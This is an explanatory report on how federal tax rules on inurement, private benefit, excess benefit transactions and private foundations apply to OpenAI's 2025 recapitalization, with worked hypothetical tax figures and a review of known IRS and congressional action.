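Federal tax law limits what private persons can take from a charity, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces those limits separately from the states. The limits are strict for people who both had influence over OpenAI's nonprofit and owned part of the company, but much looser for Microsoft, outside investors and ordinary employees, who received most of whatever the nonprofit lost. No IRS action over the recapitalization has become public.

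### The three rules

The nonprofit is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which bars a charity from passing any of its net earnings to insiders. Breaking this rule is called inurement. Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, explained in a 2024 essay that inurement occurs only when a person with influence over the charity receives an excessive benefit. A charity may pay a director a fair salary, but if it sells the director a $500,000 house for $300,000, the $200,000 discount is inurement.

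The private benefit rule also covers people with no influence over the charity. They may benefit only incidentally, meaning the benefit must be a necessary side effect of the charitable work and small compared with the public good. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court denied an exemption to a school for campaign workers because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans. The court did not need to find that the party or its candidates were insiders. The only federal penalty for breaking this rule is loss of the exemption, and Leff notes that this penalty applies only if the private benefit is substantial.

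The third rule, section 4958, taxes excess benefit transactions. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* defines these as deals in which a charity gives an insider more than it receives in return, usually measured at fair market value. Before Congress added the tax in 1996, the IRS could punish insider dealing only by revoking the charity's exemption, which the Journal of Accountancy says was often too drastic to use. The IRS can now impose the tax, revoke the exemption, or do both.

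The IRS lists these rates:

- **The insider** owes 25 percent of the excess benefit and must repay the excess with interest. An insider who doesn't repay in time owes another 200 percent of whatever remains unpaid.
- **Directors and other managers** who knowingly and willfully took part can owe 10 percent, but no more than $20,000 in total for one transaction.

The ERI Economic Research Institute's *Intermediate Sanctions* defines an insider as anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. Voting directors, chief executives and finance chiefs count automatically, as do their close relatives and any company in which insiders and their relatives hold more than 35 percent of the votes.

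### Who benefited from the recapitalization

| Group | Insiders? | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and outside investors | Probably not | Was their gain incidental to the mission? |
| Most employees | No | Was their gain incidental to the mission? |
| Officers and recent directors with equity | Yes, if they had substantial influence in the past five years | Were their new shares worth more than what they gave up? |
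| Directors with outside businesses | Yes | Did their businesses get better terms than other companies? |

Leff argued that Microsoft's profits can't be inurement because Microsoft doesn't formally control the venture. Microsoft also gave up its nonvoting observer seat on the nonprofit's board in July 2024, according to OpenAI. The IRS could reply that a company able to block the restructuring had substantial influence. But Microsoft got that power by contract to protect its investment, and it had no role in running the charity.

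It is harder to tell whether Microsoft's gain was incidental, because the law sets no dollar limit and Microsoft's result in the option model used earlier ranges from a $9 billion loss to a $103 billion gain. The need for funding easily justifies the original capped returns as a side effect of the mission. It is a weaker justification for lifting the caps on money already invested, unless Microsoft would not have consented otherwise.

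OpenAI told California in May 2025 that employee equity was necessary to attract and retain talent. That is a good reason to give new staff uncapped shares, but a weaker one for lifting the caps on interests that employees had already earned, especially employees who had since left.

The recapitalization is not known to have given shares to the directors whose companies do business with OpenAI. An excess benefit would have to reach them some other way, such as a discount on OpenAI's products for a company they own.

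The House Oversight Committee (2026) raised a similar concern about Altman. It cited press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. If OpenAI overpaid for shares in a company that Altman partly owned, the IRS could ask how much of the overpayment benefited him.

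### A capped interest becomes uncapped shares

Suppose that in October 2025 an OpenAI officer who had sat on the nonprofit's board within the previous five years exchanged an interest with an original cap of $15 billion for uncapped shares worth $20 billion. The excess benefit is $20 billion minus the value of the old interest, which was not necessarily $15 billion because a cap is a maximum payout. The old interest was worth less than that if OpenAI might never pay in full, and possibly more if the cap was rising every year.

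The table values the old interest with the option model, using the same company value and total caps as before.

| Assumption about the caps | Old interest | Excess benefit | 25% tax | Further tax if not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 60% volatility | $5.3 billion | $14.7 billion | $3.7 billion | $29.4 billion |
| Rising for ten years, 60% volatility | $13.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $13.0 billion |
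| Rising for ten years, 30% volatility | $23.7 billion | None | None | None |

In the last row, the officer gave up more than the new shares were worth. In the first row, the directors who approved the exchange would together owe at most $20,000, and they would owe nothing unless they knew enough to recognize the excess.

Greg Brockman was a director of the nonprofit until November 2023, so the five-year rule probably covers him. His stake was worth about $20 billion at closing, but his old cap is not public, and nobody has shown that he received an excess benefit.

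A case against such an officer would turn on three issues:

- **Influence:** whether the officer was an insider. A recent seat on the board would settle this.
- **Source:** whether the gain came from the charity, either directly or through a company it controlled. Treasury regulations treat a partnership as controlled only if the charity owns more than half of its profits or capital. The nonprofit reported no controlled entities for 2024 under a similar definition, so the officer could argue that the shares came from the company. The IRS could reply that the nonprofit itself gave up the residual claim, and that the law also covers indirect benefits.
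- **Value:** what both sides of the exchange were worth on 28 October 2025. Growth since then doesn't count. If the restructuring made OpenAI more valuable, part of the officer's gain came from that increase and not from the charity.

### The presumption of reasonableness

In a dispute over value, the insider normally has to show that the IRS's figure is wrong. A charity can shift that burden to the IRS by meeting three conditions:

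1. A board or committee approves the deal in advance, and none of the members who decide has a conflict of interest in it.
2. Those members obtain and rely on suitable evidence of value.
3. They record the reasons for their decision at the time.

The presumption covers transfers of property as well as pay, and the IRS's *An Introduction to I.R.C. 4958 (Intermediate Sanctions)* has a separate checklist for each.

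The nonprofit could meet the first condition more easily than it could satisfy a strict reading of Delaware's conflict rules. Under the tax test, a director has a conflict if they have a financial interest in the particular insider's deal or depend on that insider for a job or pay, so a seat on both boards would not by itself count as a conflict.

Suitable evidence of a property's value includes independent appraisals and offers from open, competitive bidding. Musk's $97.4 billion offer did not come from such bidding, so the directors could not have relied on it alone. An unpublished appraisal can count if the directors had it when they decided.

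Without the presumption, the exchange could still be lawful. The insider would just have to defend the price without its help.

Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that a court or regulator could make OpenAI transfer more equity to the nonprofit. Section 4958 could force such a transfer only on a small scale, because it requires repayment only from insiders. Insiders normally repay in cash, though they can return shares instead if the charity agrees. Nothing could be recovered from Microsoft under Section 4958 unless Microsoft counted as an insider.

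### Why control matters in a joint venture

The nonprofit's old company was a joint venture between a charity and private investors. Tax law normally treats a partnership's business as its partners' own, so a charity can lose its exemption if its main partnership serves private interests. The IRS and the courts worked out the test in cases about hospitals:

- **Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998):** The IRS compared two hospitals that had moved their assets into joint companies with businesses. One appointed most of the new board, and the company's documents put the community's health ahead of profit. It kept its exemption. The other shared control equally, had no such commitment and let its partner's subsidiary manage the business. It lost its exemption.
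- ***Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999):** A charity appointed half the managers of a surgery center, and its partner's affiliate ran the center under a long contract. The Tax Court denied the exemption because the charity had given up effective control, and an appeals court agreed.
- ***St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003):** A hospital charity had half the seats on the partnership's board, along with special powers such as dismissing the chief executive. The appeals court found the extent of its control unclear and ordered a trial, which the charity won.

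Leff explains that this test is used because people with no financial interest will probably put the mission first if they have the final say. OpenAI's lawyers therefore gave independent directors clear control of the business in 2019. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) warned that even a careful structure protects the mission only if the directors do their duty.

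The events of November 2023 support both sides of this argument. Leff said the board's power to dismiss Altman over Microsoft's objection was the clearest evidence that the structure was proper, but acknowledged that the board's quick reversal raised the question of who really had the power.

*Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature of OpenAI's Assets* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) argued that investors had taken over in practice, and compared OpenAI to the charity in *Est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), which the Tax Court described as "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations". OpenAI replied that charities often work through businesses they control, citing the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser.

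Comparing OpenAI to Mozilla leaves out the scale of outside investment in OpenAI. Mozilla's foundation owns all of its subsidiary, so no outside owners share the profits. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui said that OpenAI's founders had carefully limited private benefit at first, but that by 2024 there appeared to be "an awful lot" of it.

The new structure partly meets the standards of the hospital rulings. The nonprofit appoints every director of OpenAI Group, a power the charities in *Redlands* and *St. David's* lacked. But in the 1998 ruling, the hospital that kept its exemption had a company that was committed to putting its charitable purpose first in general. OpenAI Group's directors have that duty only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain considers this duty the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

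The rulings may matter less now because OpenAI Group is a corporation. A corporation pays its own taxes, and the law doesn't normally attribute its business to its shareholders. The nonprofit could probably have kept its exemption even under the December 2024 plan by holding shares and making grants. Control still helps the nonprofit argue that the investors' gains are a side effect of its mission, but control does not excuse an unfair exchange with an insider.

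### Public charity or private foundation

The nonprofit's new name, the OpenAI Foundation, led some commentators to suggest that it had become a private foundation, a type of charity with stricter rules. Whether a charity is a private foundation depends on legal tests, not its name, and Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity.

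The most common test is whether at least a third of a charity's financial support over five years comes from the public. Support includes gifts and investment income but not capital gains, so exchanging old rights for $130 billion of shares would not affect the result. The test also limits how much of any one donor's giving counts as public.

If the nonprofit relies on this test, dividends could cause it to fail. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows $4,433 in gifts and $686,838 in investment income, after about $5 million in gifts the year before. If the nonprofit's stake is worth $270 billion, an annual dividend of 0.1 percent would bring in $270 million. The nonprofit would then need about $135 million a year in qualifying gifts to stay at one third, or have to pass a different test.

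Private foundation status would have several consequences:

- **Business holdings:** A private foundation and its insiders can generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Treasury regulations measure this by the power to elect directors, and the nonprofit appoints all of them. It could have to give up most of its control.
- **Minimum payout:** A private foundation must pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. On the $140.2 billion of shares it held at the end of 2025, that would be $7 billion, compared with the $1 billion in grants it approved in the eight months to December 2026. At the November 2026 share price, it would be $13 billion to $14 billion.
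- **Dealings with insiders:** The law bans most sales and exchanges between a private foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price.
- **Investment tax:** A private foundation pays 1.39 percent on its net investment income, including gains from selling shares.

The nonprofit could have a defence against the limit on holdings and the payout rule. The limit excludes a business that is substantially related to the foundation's charitable purpose, and the payout rule leaves out assets used directly for that purpose. OpenAI could argue that developing AGI for humanity's benefit is the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The IRS could reply that much of the business, such as selling software to companies, is ordinary commerce.

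Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy it was significant that a $130 billion charity called a foundation had no obligation to distribute its money. Making the charity a private foundation would address his concern, but could also end its control over OpenAI, which other critics fought to preserve.

### What is known about IRS action

OpenAI's nonprofit reported no excess benefit transactions for 2024 or any earlier year in its 2024 tax return, which Altman signed in November 2025. That return does not cover the 2025 recapitalization. The nonprofit had to report whether it had engaged in any such transactions during 2025 in the return that became public in December 2026.

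It is unclear whether anyone has filed a formal complaint with the IRS about the exchange. Blackwell and colleagues alleged that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status, but they sent their petition to California's attorney general. In April 2025, that office turned down Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf and, according to OpenAI's letter, wrote that such questions were for the IRS to determine.

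In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and for a briefing on the committee that reviews its directors' and officers' conflicts. The inquiry could lead to new laws, but the House committee can't impose taxes or revoke a tax exemption.

Outsiders seldom learn that the IRS is investigating a charity because federal law makes that information confidential. People who file a complaint may get an acknowledgment but aren't told the result. The Supreme Court also held in *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976) that outsiders generally can't sue over another organization's tax treatment. A case normally becomes public only if the IRS revokes an exemption, someone contests a tax in court, or the charity discloses it.

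The lack of public action is only weak evidence that the exchange complied with tax law. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that there may have been no public challenge because profit-making is allowed as long as the charity's goals come first. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz pointed instead to regulators' depleted budgets.

The IRS generally has three years from the filing of a charity's return to tax an excess benefit, or six if the return did not adequately disclose the transaction. For the October 2025 exchange, the deadline is probably 2029 or 2032.
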